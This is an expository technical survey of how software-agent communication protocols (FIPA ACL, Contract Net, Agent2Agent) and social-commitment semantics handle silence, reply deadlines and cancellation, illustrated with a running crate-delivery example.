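# Silence, timeouts and non-response in social-commitment protocols for software agents

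## How software agents make, record and end commitments

A software agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation, for example by bidding in online auctions, ordering parts or booking freight. No outside program can operate it directly, so agents deal with each other by message, and system designers need rules for when a message binds its sender or its receiver. These rules are fairly easy to write when both parties keep replying, but harder when one party asks and the other never answers. Designers have treated that silence in four ways: as a delay for a timer to end, as an outcome that leaves nobody bound, as a breach of a duty to answer, and as consent.

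Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, trace the need for such rules to two properties of agents. Agents are autonomous, meaning only that each controls its own actions, including the messages it sends. An auction could not work if the auctioneer could set a bidder's bid by calling a function. A crude bidding program with a price limit set by its owner is as autonomous, in this sense, as a sophisticated one. Agents are also heterogeneous, because different people build them in different ways, and no builder can count on seeing the others' code.

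### What a message means

An agent communication language (ACL) is a standard set of message types for software agents, with a stated meaning for each. These types, such as request, propose, agree, refuse and cancel, are called communicative acts. The idea comes from the philosopher John Austin, who held that saying something is often a way of doing something. For example, a judge who declares a couple married creates the marriage by saying so. ACL designers therefore separated a message's type from its content. With the content "the shipment will arrive on Wednesday", an agent can use an inform to assert that this is true, a request to ask the receiver to make it true, or a query to ask whether it is true.

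The early languages used mentalist semantics, in which a message means what its sender believes and intends. In KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which came out of a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, an agent may send a "tell" only if it believes the content, and the agent that receives it adds the content to its own beliefs. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later produced a more rigorous standard, the Agent Communication Language (ACL). Its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) lists 22 communicative acts and defines them formally in terms of belief and intention.

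FIPA defines agreeing to a request as informing the requester of an intention. Let i be the agent that agrees, j the agent that asked, and φ a condition attached to the agreement. Then agree(j, act, φ) is the same message as inform(j, α), where α stands for "i intends to do the act once φ holds". Agent i may send it only if i believes α and does not believe that j already has a view on α. Agent i hopes that j will come to believe α. In FIPA's example, one agent asks another to take a box to a certain location, and the other agrees but adds that the job has low priority. By the definition, the first agent has now learned something about the second agent's intentions, but the formula does not represent any obligation to deliver the box.

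In an example from Chopra and Singh, a merchant's agent tells a customer's agent that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, and it does not arrive. The merchant may have believed the message, lied, or been unsure and sent it anyway to close the sale. Chopra and Singh point out that the customer could not tell which without auditing the merchant's databases, and ordinary business does not rely on such audits. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, made the stronger claim that even someone who knows exactly how an agent works cannot determine a unique set of beliefs and intentions for it. If that is right, nobody can check whether an agent follows a rule requiring sincerity. Such a rule can still work where one developer writes all the agents, but that developer has little need for a public standard.

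The alternative is social semantics, in which a message changes who owes what to whom. In Singh's examples, a raised hand at an auction counts as a bid, whatever the person intended, and a click on "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge to the buyer's card. His scheme still includes beliefs, since an agent that informs another of p becomes publicly committed both to p being true and to believing p. The second commitment is hard to test, though two contradictory messages sent at about the same time might reveal a breach.

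Singh is the best-known critic of mentalist semantics and a main builder of its rival, so his verdict alone should not settle the matter. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) sets out the positions of nine researchers who disagreed about a good deal, but all accepted that a language for open systems, whose members have different owners, must rest on social concepts, and that FIPA's semantics does not suit such systems. Several of them had built social approaches of their own, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Two, Jones and Artikis, doubted that commitments alone were enough. According to Chopra and Singh, developers kept using FIPA's message-exchange protocols and platform design but not its formal semantics.

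### The parts of a commitment

A social commitment is a public record that one agent owes another something, whatever either of them privately believes or intends. The usual notation has four places:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor is the agent that owes, and the creditor is the agent that is owed. The antecedent is the condition that triggers the debt, and the consequent is what is then owed. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, used an older form, C(x, y, G, p), which has no antecedent but includes G, the group within which the commitment arises. The group resolves disputes between debtor and creditor. For example, an online marketplace acts as G when it closes the account of a winning bidder who will not pay. Later authors mostly omit G from the formula but assume that something like it exists.

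One example will serve from here on. On Monday a buyer's agent asks a carrier's agent to deliver a crate by Friday for 100 euros, and wants an answer by noon on Tuesday. Say also that payment is due by the end of Wednesday. The carrier's side of the deal is then:

C(carrier, buyer, 100 euros paid by Wednesday, crate delivered by Friday)

This formula does not oblige the buyer to pay. Similarly, in an example from *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019), a merchant who commits to providing a coffee for $9 does not thereby commit the customer to buying one. A carrier that wanted to deliver first and be paid later would need a second commitment, C(buyer, carrier, crate delivered by Friday, 100 euros paid), with the buyer as debtor. The formula also does not specify who must bring about the conditions, so the buyer's bank may send the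 money and a subcontractor may deliver the crate. In some commitments, the creditor would prefer that the antecedent never came true, as when an insurer promises to pay a driver's medical bills after an accident.

The scheme includes dates in a commitment's conditions and depends on how they affect whether those conditions are true. Telang and colleagues use the example "the package has arrived by 11am", which is false at first. If the package arrives in time, the statement becomes true and stays true. If 11am passes without a package, the statement becomes permanently false. A false condition may therefore still become true or may no longer be able to, and a commitment can change state merely because a deadline has passed.

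### The eight states

Telang and colleagues give a commitment eight possible states and draw the permitted moves between them as a diagram. The table gives the same moves in words.

| State | How a commitment gets there |
|---|---|
| Null | Nobody has created it yet |
| Conditional | The debtor creates it while the antecedent is not yet true |
| Detached | The antecedent comes true, so that the debtor now owes the consequent (or it was true already when the debtor created the commitment) |
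| Satisfied | The consequent comes true while the commitment is conditional or detached |
| Violated | The commitment is detached, and either the consequent can no longer come true or the debtor cancels |
| Expired | The commitment is conditional, and the antecedent can no longer come true |
| Terminated | The debtor cancels while the commitment is conditional, or the creditor releases the debtor from a conditional or detached one |
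| Pending | The debtor suspends a conditional or detached commitment, which it may later reactivate |

Applying this to the crate requires defining what each message does. In Chopra and Singh's bookshop example, an offer creates the merchant's commitment, a rejection releases the merchant from it, and a notice of payment or delivery declares that the relevant condition now holds. In the crate example, the carrier's agree message creates the commitment.

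In a successful exchange, the commitment is still null after Monday's request and becomes conditional when the carrier agrees at ten on Tuesday. On Wednesday the buyer pays the 100 euros, which detaches the commitment. When the crate arrives on Friday morning, the commitment is satisfied and the carrier owes nothing more. Either party, or a marketplace monitoring them, can verify each step from the messages, the payment and the crate, without asking what the carrier intended.

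The remaining states apply when the deal does not go to plan. If the buyer has not paid by the end of Wednesday, the commitment expires and the carrier can send its truck elsewhere. If the buyer pays but the crate has not arrived by the end of Friday, the carrier has violated the commitment. A carrier that cancels on Tuesday afternoon, before the buyer has paid, terminates the commitment, but one that cancels on Thursday, after payment, violates it. The carrier would suspend the commitment if it put the job on hold during a strike and resumed it afterwards.

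A commitment counts as satisfied whenever its consequent comes true, whether or not its antecedent ever did. A carrier that delivers on Tuesday evening without being paid has therefore satisfied its commitment, and if the buyer never committed to anything, the buyer owes nothing. The date on the payment also matters, because without it "100 euros paid" can never become permanently false. The buyer could then let Friday pass, pay on Saturday and, on a literal reading of the definitions, put the carrier in violation of a commitment it could no longer keep.

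Antecedents can also have several parts. Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, sets out rules of inference for commitments, among them this one:

C(debtor, creditor, r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → C(debtor, creditor, s, u)

When one part of the antecedent comes true, the commitment then depends only on the other part. If the carrier had agreed to deliver once the buyer had paid and packed the crate, then after payment it would be committed to delivering once the buyer had packed the crate. When every part has been met, the antecedent is "true" and the commitment is unconditional. Singh treats conditional commitments as the basic kind and unconditional ones as this special case. Another of his rules removes the commitment as soon as its consequent, u, holds, since there is nothing left to bring about.

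### The six operations

Most of these moves need somebody to make them. In his ontology, Singh lists six operations:

- **Create:** the debtor brings the commitment into being, for instance by promising, or by taking on a role that carries it.
- **Discharge:** the debtor satisfies the commitment through whatever action makes the promised condition true.
- **Cancel:** the debtor withdraws from its own commitment, within the rules of the group.
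- **Release:** the creditor, or the group, frees the debtor.
- **Delegate:** the new debtor, or the group, moves the debt from the old debtor to the new one.
- **Assign:** the creditor, or the group, passes the claim to another creditor.

An agent can perform five of these by sending a message. It can discharge a commitment that way only if the thing promised is itself a message; a carrier that promised to deliver a crate has to deliver it. FIPA uses "cancel" for a message in which the agent that made a request tells the other that it no longer intends the action to happen. In the crate example, the buyer would send that message, whereas in Singh's sense the carrier is the one that cancels. Authors also differ over who may cancel, and with what consequences.

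No operation lets one agent make another the debtor of a commitment, a principle that Telang and colleagues state explicitly. Chopra and Singh list attempting this among the standard design errors. In their example, a bookseller called EBook sends a customer, Alice, a message that purports to commit another seller, BookWorld, to supplying her with a book. The solution is for BookWorld to commit beforehand to accepting work that EBook passes on. EBook can then send BookWorld an instruction, and BookWorld makes the commitment to Alice itself.

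So Monday's request cannot by itself commit the carrier. Some languages give such a request its own state, called a precommitment, which is a commitment offered to its would-be debtor but not yet accepted. A request can also bind an agent without violating the principle if the agent consented earlier. Singh describes an agent with a policy of altruism, under which it creates the matching commitment whenever a member of its group makes a request. If the agent holds a role that requires such altruism, it is committed to the group to follow that policy. A carrier that had signed a framework contract of this sort would be bound by the request without saying anything further, but the carrier in the example has signed no contract.

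### When the carrier does not answer

Suppose the buyer has received no reply by noon on Tuesday. Under the eight-state scheme, the commitment is still null and will remain null for as long as the carrier stays silent, because the diagram has no transition for a missing reply. The notation describes commitments, not messages, so the formula omits the Tuesday reply deadline and mentions only Wednesday and Friday.

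Telang and colleagues deliberately leave out timeouts as inessential to their study of how an agent's commitments fit with its goals. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, include a rule for a planning program under which a conditional commitment expires when a timeout has occurred. But such a rule can only end a commitment that already exists, and the carrier has not created one.

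The buyer can protect itself in the same way. If Monday's message had been a binding offer, the buyer could have written it as C(buyer, carrier, carrier agrees by Tuesday noon and crate delivered by Friday, 100 euros paid). If the carrier hasn't agreed by then, the first half of the antecedent becomes permanently false, the offer expires, and the buyer may hire someone else without violating the commitment. The formula covers only what the buyer owes, so it doesn't determine whether the carrier has done anything wrong.

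In Singh's social semantics, the receiver of a request must, in a sense, explicitly accept it before becoming committed, unless the social context has already committed the receiver. The requester also claims to the group that the receiver will eventually take on the requested commitment. On that reading, a carrier that never answers makes the buyer's claim false, which oddly puts the buyer at fault. This does little harm in practice, because "eventually" sets no deadline and so the claim can't be proved false on any given date. The lack of a deadline also means that the semantics doesn't help a buyer who has had no answer by noon.

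What the buyer would most like to know is why nothing came. There are four possible causes.

**The network lost a message.** If it lost the request, the carrier doesn't know that anyone asked. Losing the carrier's agree message is worse, because the two parties' records then differ. The carrier has created a commitment and may be holding a truck for Friday, while the buyer's record still shows the commitment as null. Telang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming synchronous communication, so that debtor and creditor always see a commitment in the same state. Chopra, in his own section of *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, considers this assumption unrealistic. He writes that in any real system messages may cross in transit and each agent keeps its own record of the conversation, with no master copy. Agreement between debtor and creditor about which commitments are in force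 is called alignment. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) proposed a set of operations and messaging patterns meant to secure alignment even when messages are slow and the parties observe different things.

**The carrier crashed.** Its program may have stopped before or after reading the request. When it restarts, it may find the request still waiting or have no trace of it.

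**The carrier is slow.** It is still checking whether a truck is free, and its *agree* message will arrive at 12:20. By then the buyer may have written to another carrier.

Strategic silence is withholding an answer to avoid or delay being bound. In this case, the carrier has read the request and could answer in time, but chooses not to. It may be waiting to see whether a better-paid load turns up for Friday.

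The pioneers of the social approach knew that agents might stay silent. Singh opens his paper on social semantics by contrasting messages with physical contact. One agent may have no choice about bumping into another, but it need not reply to anything: "if it is willing to handle the consequences, it can maintain silence". He counts this freedom as part of what makes communication special, but doesn't specify the consequences. Chopra and Singh go further, holding that requiring an agent to produce any message violates its autonomy, which authors who believe in a duty to answer have to reject.

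At noon, the buyer cannot tell the four causes apart. Two of them, slowness and strategic silence, may differ only in what the carrier intends, and social semantics was developed so that nobody would have to establish what another agent intends. A public record can show that the carrier sent nothing by the deadline, but not why. A protocol can attach the same consequence to all four causes, in which case it will sometimes treat a crashed carrier as if it had stayed silent strategically, or it can require further public evidence, such as a receipt for the request, that distinguishes some of the causes.

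## The view that silence is a delay for a timer to end: FIPA and its successors

At noon on Tuesday the buyer doesn't know why the carrier has not answered. On the engineering view of silence, it doesn't need to know, because in every case its program is waiting for something that may never arrive. A timer ends the wait. The buyer can set one alone, without a receipt from the carrier, a referee or any theory of the carrier's intentions. When the time is up, the program asks again, asks another carrier or gives up, as its owner decided beforehand.

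On this view a general standard should also stop there, because what the waiting party can infer from silence depends on the kind of exchange. The interaction protocols of FIPA (2002), each of which fixes the order of messages for one kind of exchange, support this point. In the English Auction protocol, which FIPA had published only as an experimental specification, the auctioneer calls out rising prices and ends the auction once a call brings no bid, so silence means that no one is bidding at that price. In the Subscribe protocol, one agent asks to be told about some value, such as an exchange rate, and the other sends a message whenever the value changes. Silence normally means that the value has not changed, although a crashed agent would also send nothing. A standard that gave silence a single meaning would be wrong for at least one of these protocols.

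### Smith's contract net

Deadlines for collecting offers from other programs are older than FIPA. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers, called nodes, that work together on one large problem. In its main example, scattered sensors and processors build a map of vehicle traffic. A node with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and announces it to the other nodes. Nodes that could do the task send bids, and the manager awards the contract to one or more of them. Each announcement includes an expiration time, the deadline for bids.

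To save traffic, Smith designed the protocol so that many nodes that hear an announcement never reply. The announcement lists conditions that a bidder must meet, so unsuitable nodes stay quiet, and only idle nodes bid. Some nodes also delay their bids on purpose. A sensor gives preference to the nearest manager, so it keeps listening to new announcements until just before the deadline of the nearest manager it has heard from, then bids. To that manager, the sensor looks much like a carrier holding out for a better-paid load. The delay does little harm, because all the nodes are working on the same problem and a sensor close to its manager has less trouble communicating.

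If the manager has not awarded the contract by the deadline, it may take the best bid it has or announce the task again, either at once or after a wait. Smith called late bids "not catastrophic". At worst, the manager ends up with a less suitable contractor.

Smith did see that a manager with no bids might need to know why. Every node may be busy, the idle ones may prefer other tasks, or no node may be capable of the work. Repeating the announcement is pointless if no node is capable, but may succeed otherwise. His remedy was the "immediate response bid". The manager announces the task again and asks for an answer at once, and a node that isn't bidding returns BUSY, INELIGIBLE or LOW RANKING. If every node is busy, the manager waits. If every node is ineligible, it can loosen its conditions. If they all rank the task low, it can wait until they finish the work they prefer, or do the task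 itself.

A carrier that stays silent for strategic reasons could take the job but hopes for something better, so its honest reply would be LOW RANKING. Smith's nodes have no reason to hide this, but a carrier in a market does, because the buyer would go elsewhere at once. How well it works to ask an agent why it was silent therefore depends on the agent's honesty.

Bids in Smith's system are binding, and a node may have several outstanding at once. If two managers award it contracts, it queues them. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, but that would have required at least one more message per contract. Losing bidders receive no message, because Smith thought notifying them would probably increase traffic greatly. Queueing suits computers that can do the jobs in turn, but a carrier with one truck could not queue two crates that are both due on Friday.

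### FIPA's reply deadline

FIPA's *ACL Message Structure Specification* (2002) gave the deadline a standard place in the message. One of its 13 message parameters, "reply-by", gives the latest time by which the sender "would like to receive a reply". The deadline is defined as a wish, with no consequence for missing it. It is also optional, since only the message type is compulsory.

The sender's clock determines the deadline. Smith had assumed that all the clocks in his network agreed, but the clocks of agents with different owners may differ slightly. A carrier whose clock is five minutes slow could answer when that clock shows 11:58 and still be late.

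The deadline also covers only the next message in the exchange, and FIPA warns developers not to confuse it with the time by which the whole exchange should end. In the crate example, a reply-by of noon on Tuesday applies to the carrier's agree or refuse message, not to the delivery, so the buyer has to put the Friday date in the content of the request.

A late answer is at least easy to recognise. FIPA requires the initiator, the agent that starts an exchange, to give the conversation a globally unique identifier, which the other agent must repeat in every message. When the carrier's agree arrives at 12:20, the buyer's program can match it to Monday's request. The protocol the two agents are using determines what the program should do next.

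### A request that need not bring an early answer

The Request protocol is FIPA's simplest pattern for getting another agent to do something. The initiator sends a request to the other agent, called the participant. If the participant declines, it sends refuse. If it accepts, it may send agree, and it must later send either failure or a message that the work is done, with or without the results.

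The agree message has been optional since a revision of November 2002. FIPA gives the example of an action so quick that the participant can finish it before the reply-by time. This is sensible for small jobs. If the buyer asks for the tracking number of an earlier crate, the carrier can send it without first agreeing to do so.

The participant can decide well before it sends any message. In FIPA's description, a condition called "agreed" becomes true once the participant has accepted, and the initiator may learn of this only when the work is finished. Suppose a buyer asks a carrier for a tracking number by noon and has heard nothing by 11:30. The carrier may still be deciding, or it may have accepted and be looking up the number. It may have refused in a message that the network lost or has not yet delivered, or it may never have received the request.

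A commitment is a public record, so the carrier cannot create one by accepting privately. If it accepts privately and then abandons the job without reporting a failure, it breaks FIPA's rule that a participant must report the outcome, but only the carrier can know this. The noon deadline doesn't resolve the problem, because FIPA's text for the Request protocol mentions the reply-by time only to explain why agree is optional, and gives no rule for what happens when it passes.

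FIPA's definition of refuse also creates a problem for a carrier that could do a job but would rather not. An agent may send refuse only if it believes that the action is not feasible. FIPA's examples are an agent that lacks the necessary privilege and a customer whose account holds too little money. A carrier that has an empty truck but hopes for a better-paid load doesn't believe that delivery is impossible, so it can't truthfully send refuse. It can't truthfully send agree either, since that would report an intention it doesn't have. On a literal reading of the Request protocol, this carrier can avoid making a false statement only by staying silent.

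An implementer could avoid this result by treating willingness as one of the "implicit" preconditions that FIPA mentions, and many would probably do so without noticing the problem. FIPA did consider agents that might not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but it put such cases outside the specification's scope in a footnote to the definitions of two other messages, confirm and disconfirm.

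### The Contract Net protocol

FIPA's Contract Net protocol adapts Smith's design to agents that may have different owners. It adds messages of acceptance and rejection, so that a losing bidder learns that it has lost. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The initiator sends a call for proposals to m agents and receives n answers.
2. Of these answers, i are refusals and j = n − i are proposals.
3. The initiator rejects k of the proposals and accepts the remaining l = j − k.

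Suppose the buyer calls ten carriers, of which five propose, two refuse and three send nothing. The buyer accepts one proposal and rejects the other four. The three silent carriers have broken FIPA's rule that participants who don't propose "must refuse". The specification sets no penalty for this, and its notation allows for it by using different letters for the number of agents called and the number of answers received.

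According to FIPA, the call for proposals needs a deadline because the initiator has to know when it has received all the replies, and one silent participant could otherwise keep it waiting indefinitely. Once the reply-by time passes, the initiator evaluates the proposals it has. Any proposal that arrives later is automatically rejected, with lateness given as the reason. This is stricter than Smith's treatment. The buyer can lose the cheapest offer if it comes 20 minutes late, but every bidder knows when the bidding closes.

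The engineering view works best here. A participant that misses the deadline loses only its chance at the work, so the buyer can apply the rule without knowing whether the participant crashed or chose not to reply. The rule also limits one kind of strategic silence. A carrier waiting for a better-paid load can stay silent until noon, but after that it can no longer bid for this crate.

The deadline does much less for the carriers that answered. FIPA makes a proposal binding, so that the carrier acquires a commitment to do the work once the buyer accepts. In the notation for commitments, each proposal creates:

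C(carrier, buyer, buyer accepts, crate delivered by Friday)

After noon, the buyer is supposed to send each of the five bidders an acceptance or a rejection. FIPA sets no deadline for this and doesn't specify what happens if the buyer sends neither. The antecedent "buyer accepts" has no date, so the commitment never expires. On a literal reading, the buyer could accept on Thursday evening and expect delivery the next day, which gives a silent buyer something like a free option on five trucks. The formal definition of propose doesn't give the carrier a time limit either. The proposer will adopt the intention to act whenever the other agent has asked for the action and the conditions hold.

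A carrier's programmer can protect it by adding "accepted by three o'clock on Tuesday" to the conditions that FIPA allows in a proposal, so that the commitment expires if the buyer has not accepted by then. Putting a reply-by time on the proposal is less effective because it states only when the carrier would like an answer.

Other FIPA protocols leave the same gap. In the Propose protocol, one agent offers to do something and the other accepts or rejects the offer, but the description of the exchange mentions no deadline. The Iterated Contract Net allows several rounds of bidding, and FIPA lists three ways for it to end: the initiator accepts one or more bids, the initiator rejects every bid without issuing a new call, or all the participants refuse to bid. If the initiator receives bids in the second round and then sends nothing more, the protocol reaches none of these endings.

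### Cancelling a request

FIPA's cancel message, which comes from the agent that made the request, has this formal definition:

cancel(j, a) = disconfirm(j, Iᵢ Done(a))

Here i is the sender, j is the receiver, a is the action, and Iᵢ Done(a) stands for "i intends that a be done". To disconfirm a statement is to tell another agent that it is false, when that agent believes it or thinks it likely. Agent i may therefore cancel only if it no longer intends the action and believes that j still thinks, or suspects, that i intends it. By cancelling, i hopes to change j's beliefs.

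A carrier that receives a cancel message learns that the buyer no longer wants the delivery, but the buyer has not asked it to keep the crate off the truck. FIPA states that to stop an action, the buyer must send a separate request, which the carrier is "free to ignore". Smith's contractors, by contrast, stopped work when a manager sent a termination message, and also ended any subcontracts they had given out. Smith could assume obedience because all his nodes worked for one system, whereas FIPA could not assume that the buyer controls the carrier's program.

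FIPA's prose sometimes gives cancel a stronger effect than the formula does. An agent can use request-when to ask for an action as soon as a condition comes true. FIPA describes the receiver as taking on a commitment, which lasts until the condition comes true, the requester cancels, or the receiver decides that it can no longer honour the commitment and sends refuse. Here cancel ends the commitment, much as a creditor's release would, but the formula still represents only a change of belief. For the related messages request-whenever and subscribe, FIPA recommends ending the arrangement with cancel but concedes that the formal model might not properly capture the effect.

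At any point in a protocol, the initiator may send a cancel message, which opens a small exchange that FIPA calls a meta-protocol. According to FIPA, the message should "roughly" mean that the initiator has lost interest and that the two sides should end the interaction in a way acceptable to both. The participant then reports either that the interaction is over or that the cancellation failed.

Only the initiator can start this exchange, so a carrier with an unanswered bid can't use it to withdraw. FIPA also sets no deadline for the participant's reply and has no rule for what happens if none comes. Suppose the carrier has agreed, and the buyer cancels on Wednesday morning and hears nothing. The buyer may end up with two trucks on Friday if it hires another carrier, or none if it doesn't.

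### When an agent does not understand

Not-understood is the only message in FIPA's library that every compliant agent must implement. An agent may send it at any point, in reply to any message, to indicate that it has done nothing as a result. FIPA adds that a not-understood message "may" end the interaction, and that ending the interaction "may imply" that any commitments made during it are null and void.

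This clause could have a large effect on the crate delivery. Suppose the carrier agrees on Tuesday, the buyer pays on Wednesday, and on Thursday the buyer sends a message in the same conversation asking where the crate is. The Request protocol doesn't provide for such a question, so a program that follows it strictly may accurately reply that it does not understand. The clause can then be read to mean that only the question has failed, or that the interaction is over and the carrier no longer owes the delivery the buyer has paid for. FIPA gives no test for choosing between these readings, so the two parties' programs may adopt different ones and disagree about whether a commitment exists.

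A carrier that regretted the deal could also send the message on purpose. It would have to include a reason, but FIPA does not guarantee that the receiver will be able to understand it. The specification qualifies the clause only for protocols with several participants, such as Contract Net, where one participant's failure to understand may not justify ending the interaction with the others.

### What FIPA left to implementers

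FIPA knew that its protocols were incomplete. Several of its specifications, including those for Request and Contract Net, end with the same paragraph, in which FIPA describes the protocol as a pattern for a simple type of interaction and predicts that real uses will almost certainly need more. The paragraph then lists some matters that the specification "explicitly" does not address: the effects of cancelling actions, asynchrony (messages that are slow or cross in transit), abnormal or unexpected termination, and nested protocols. An agent that stops answering mid-exchange is a clear case of abnormal termination.

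This choice makes sense because FIPA's 56 member organisations were writing for many kinds of agent, and a rule for what happens to a half-loaded truck after a cancellation would be no use to an agent that books hotel rooms. But two programs can each follow the standard correctly and still disagree about whether a deal stands. FIPA says developers should elaborate the patterns, which solves the problem only if both developers elaborate them in the same way.

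In one FIPA protocol, an agent reports another's failure. A broker passes an agent's message to other agents and returns their answers. If the broker detects that an agent carrying out the exchange has failed, it sends a failure message to the original sender, which then has an answer instead of silence. FIPA leaves the method of detection to whoever builds the broker.

JADE, a widely used Java toolkit for building FIPA agents, fills part of the gap. Its ready-made code for the initiator's side of the Request protocol turns the reply-by time into a local timer. When all the participants have answered or the time runs out, JADE passes whatever answers have arrived to a method in which the application's programmer decides what a missing answer means. If the initiator has sent several requests with different deadlines, the earliest one applies. If none of them has a deadline, perhaps because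 the programmer forgot to set one, the code waits indefinitely, which is the problem FIPA warned about in its Contract Net protocol. The agent's other activities can continue in the meantime.

### The Agent2Agent protocol

The closest current counterpart to FIPA's work is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025 for AI agents from different suppliers. Current tools support version 1.0.0, which MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list as the target of a release of 2 November 2026. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as opaque, meaning they cooperate without access to each other's memory, plans or tools. The protocol is also designed for long jobs, including jobs that wait for a person to act.

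A2A deals with early silence by separating the acknowledgement of a request from its outcome. An agent that receives a message must respond immediately. It can answer a simple question directly, but for anything longer it returns a "task", a record with an identifier that the requesting program, called the client, can use to follow the work. The client can request the task's current state at any time, keep a connection open for updates, or give an address where the agent should send them.

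If the buyer's request for a crate went out over A2A, the carrier's agent would have to return a task or a direct reply on Monday. The buyer's agent would then know that the request hadn't been lost, which it couldn't know under FIPA's Request protocol if the participant omitted agree. The definition of the operation doesn't set a time limit for "immediately", but a client that gets no response can treat the silence as a connection or program failure within seconds, without waiting until Tuesday.

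According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, a task can be in one of nine states, and what the client has to do depends on which. In Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference, "submitted" means that the agent has acknowledged the task, and "working" means that it is actively processing it. "Unspecified" means that the task's condition is unknown. In two other states the agent has paused, in one for more input and in the other for authorisation. The remaining four are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a task in a final state cannot restart, so a client that wants more work has to open a new task.

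These states describe the progress of work, and none corresponds to a commitment. "Rejected" serves the same purpose as FIPA's refuse, but "submitted" is only an acknowledgement, and an agent that reports "working" has not promised to finish by Friday. A buyer and a carrier that wanted such a promise would have to include it in the content of their messages and agree separately on what it means.

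Cancellation is no more certain than it was under FIPA. The agent tries to cancel the task and returns its updated state, but the specification doesn't guarantee success. The work may already be finished, or the agent may not support cancellation at that stage. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* reference says that if the agent supports cancellation, clients should expect no more updates on a task after they cancel it. A client therefore can't tell from silence alone whether the agent canceled the task or crashed. The returned state can also mislead. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* page, which documents Agno's own software, warns that the status "canceled" acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that a running program has stopped, so the buyer's record could show the task as canceled while the truck is on its way.

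An agent can also stop reporting after it has returned a task. The definitions of the operations for sending a message, checking a task and subscribing to its updates set no limit on how long a task may remain "submitted" or "working". If the client keeps a connection open, the agent must first send the task, but it may then send no updates while the task has not reached a final state. Each status can include the time the agent recorded it, which lets the client see, for example, that the latest update is a day old and apply its own deadline. The definition of the send operation also sets no deadline for the client to supply input when the agent has paused for it.

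A carrier that hopes for a better-paid load can therefore reply promptly and still delay its decision. Its agent can return a task within a second on Monday and leave it marked "submitted" until Friday. The buyer would know that its request had arrived, but on Tuesday it could not tell whether the agent had crashed or the carrier was checking its trucks or holding out for a better load.

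## The view that silence leaves nobody bound

A timer ends the buyer's wait at noon, but it does not determine what the buyer and the carrier owe each other after that. Some researchers who take the social approach hold that they owe each other nothing. The carrier has no duty to deliver because it never accepted the request, and the buyer may hire someone else because the request has expired.

### The argument from autonomy

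The argument for this view starts from a principle in Fornara and Colombetti's *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (2002): "one cannot directly commit somebody else". If silence is not acceptance either, a carrier that does not answer a buyer's request owes nothing, however urgently the buyer needs the crate moved. This fits Singh's remark that an agent may keep silent if it is willing to handle the consequences. Here the consequences are mild, since there is simply no deal. The premise that silence is not acceptance is easier to dispute than the first, because contract law allows exceptions to it.

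The principle about debtors also has a limit, since Fornara and Colombetti apply it where the context sets up no relationship of authority between the agents. In *A Logical Model of Social Commitment for Agent Communication*, Verdicchio and Colombetti define an order as a message that commits its receiver without any acceptance, although the sender needs special powers to issue one. A delivery program that worked under the buyer's authority could therefore owe a delivery without having answered. The carrier in the example is an independent firm, so the buyer can only request a delivery.

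Autonomy explains why silence does not bind the carrier, but it doesn't explain why the buyer's request should ever end. Verdicchio and Colombetti's logic shows that these are separate matters. In it, a request creates a precommitment, and an axiom fixes how long the precommitment lasts. In simplified notation:

request made → A (precommitment stands Z⁺ (someone accepts it ∨ someone cancels it))

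Here A means "on every possible future", and Z⁺ means "until, and not afterwards".

The axiom contains no deadline, so the precommitment lasts until someone accepts or cancels it. The carrier isn't bound while it stays silent, but it could wait until Thursday and then accept. To prevent a late acceptance, either the buyer has to cancel the precommitment or the protocol has to cancel it automatically. A time-out therefore protects the buyer, which needs to know when it can make other plans.

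### The commitment object

Fornara and Colombetti treat a commitment as an object in the programmer's sense: a record with fixed fields and a fixed list of operations, called methods, that can change it. The fields are an identifier, the debtor, the creditor, the state, the content, the condition and the time-out. In their notation, which omits the time-out, a commitment looks like this:

Cᵢ(state, debtor, creditor, content | condition)

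The content is the consequent and the condition is the antecedent, so they appear in the reverse of the usual order. Each is a statement tied to a period. "The crate arrives" has to become true at some point before the end of Friday, whereas "the price is 5 dollars" might have to stay true for a whole week. A part of the system called the notifier marks the delivery as true when the crate arrives, or as false if Friday ends without it, and cannot change the mark afterwards.

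An object can be in one of seven states. It starts out empty, and may then become a precommitment, conditional, active, fulfilled, violated or cancelled. "Active" corresponds to detached in the eight-state scheme, and "cancelled" covers both terminated and expired. Some moves between states need an agent to call a method, and the system makes the others automatically through five numbered update rules and the time-out.

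| Move | Who or what causes it | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make commitment | Debtor | Empty | Conditional |
| Make precommitment | Creditor | Empty | Precommitment |
| Accept precommitment | Debtor | Precommitment | Conditional |
| Reject precommitment | Debtor | Precommitment | Cancelled |
| Cancel precommitment | Creditor | Precommitment | Cancelled |
| Cancel commitment | Creditor | Conditional | Cancelled |
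| Time-out | The time allowed for a reply runs out | Precommitment | Cancelled |
| Rule 1 | The content becomes true | Active | Fulfilled |
| Rule 2 | The content becomes false | Active | Violated |
| Rule 3 | The condition becomes true | Conditional | Active |
| Rule 4 | The condition becomes false | Conditional | Cancelled |
| Rule 5 | The content becomes true | Precommitment | Fulfilled |

An unconditional promise has no separate method. The debtor makes a commitment whose condition is already true, and rule 3 makes it active at once. "Cancel" is the creditor's act here, so it corresponds to what Singh calls release. A debtor can reject a precommitment but has no method for withdrawing after accepting it.

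### A request with no answer

Leave the payment aside for a moment and suppose that the buyer simply asks for the delivery. Its request creates this object:

C₁(precommitment, carrier, buyer, crate delivered by Friday)

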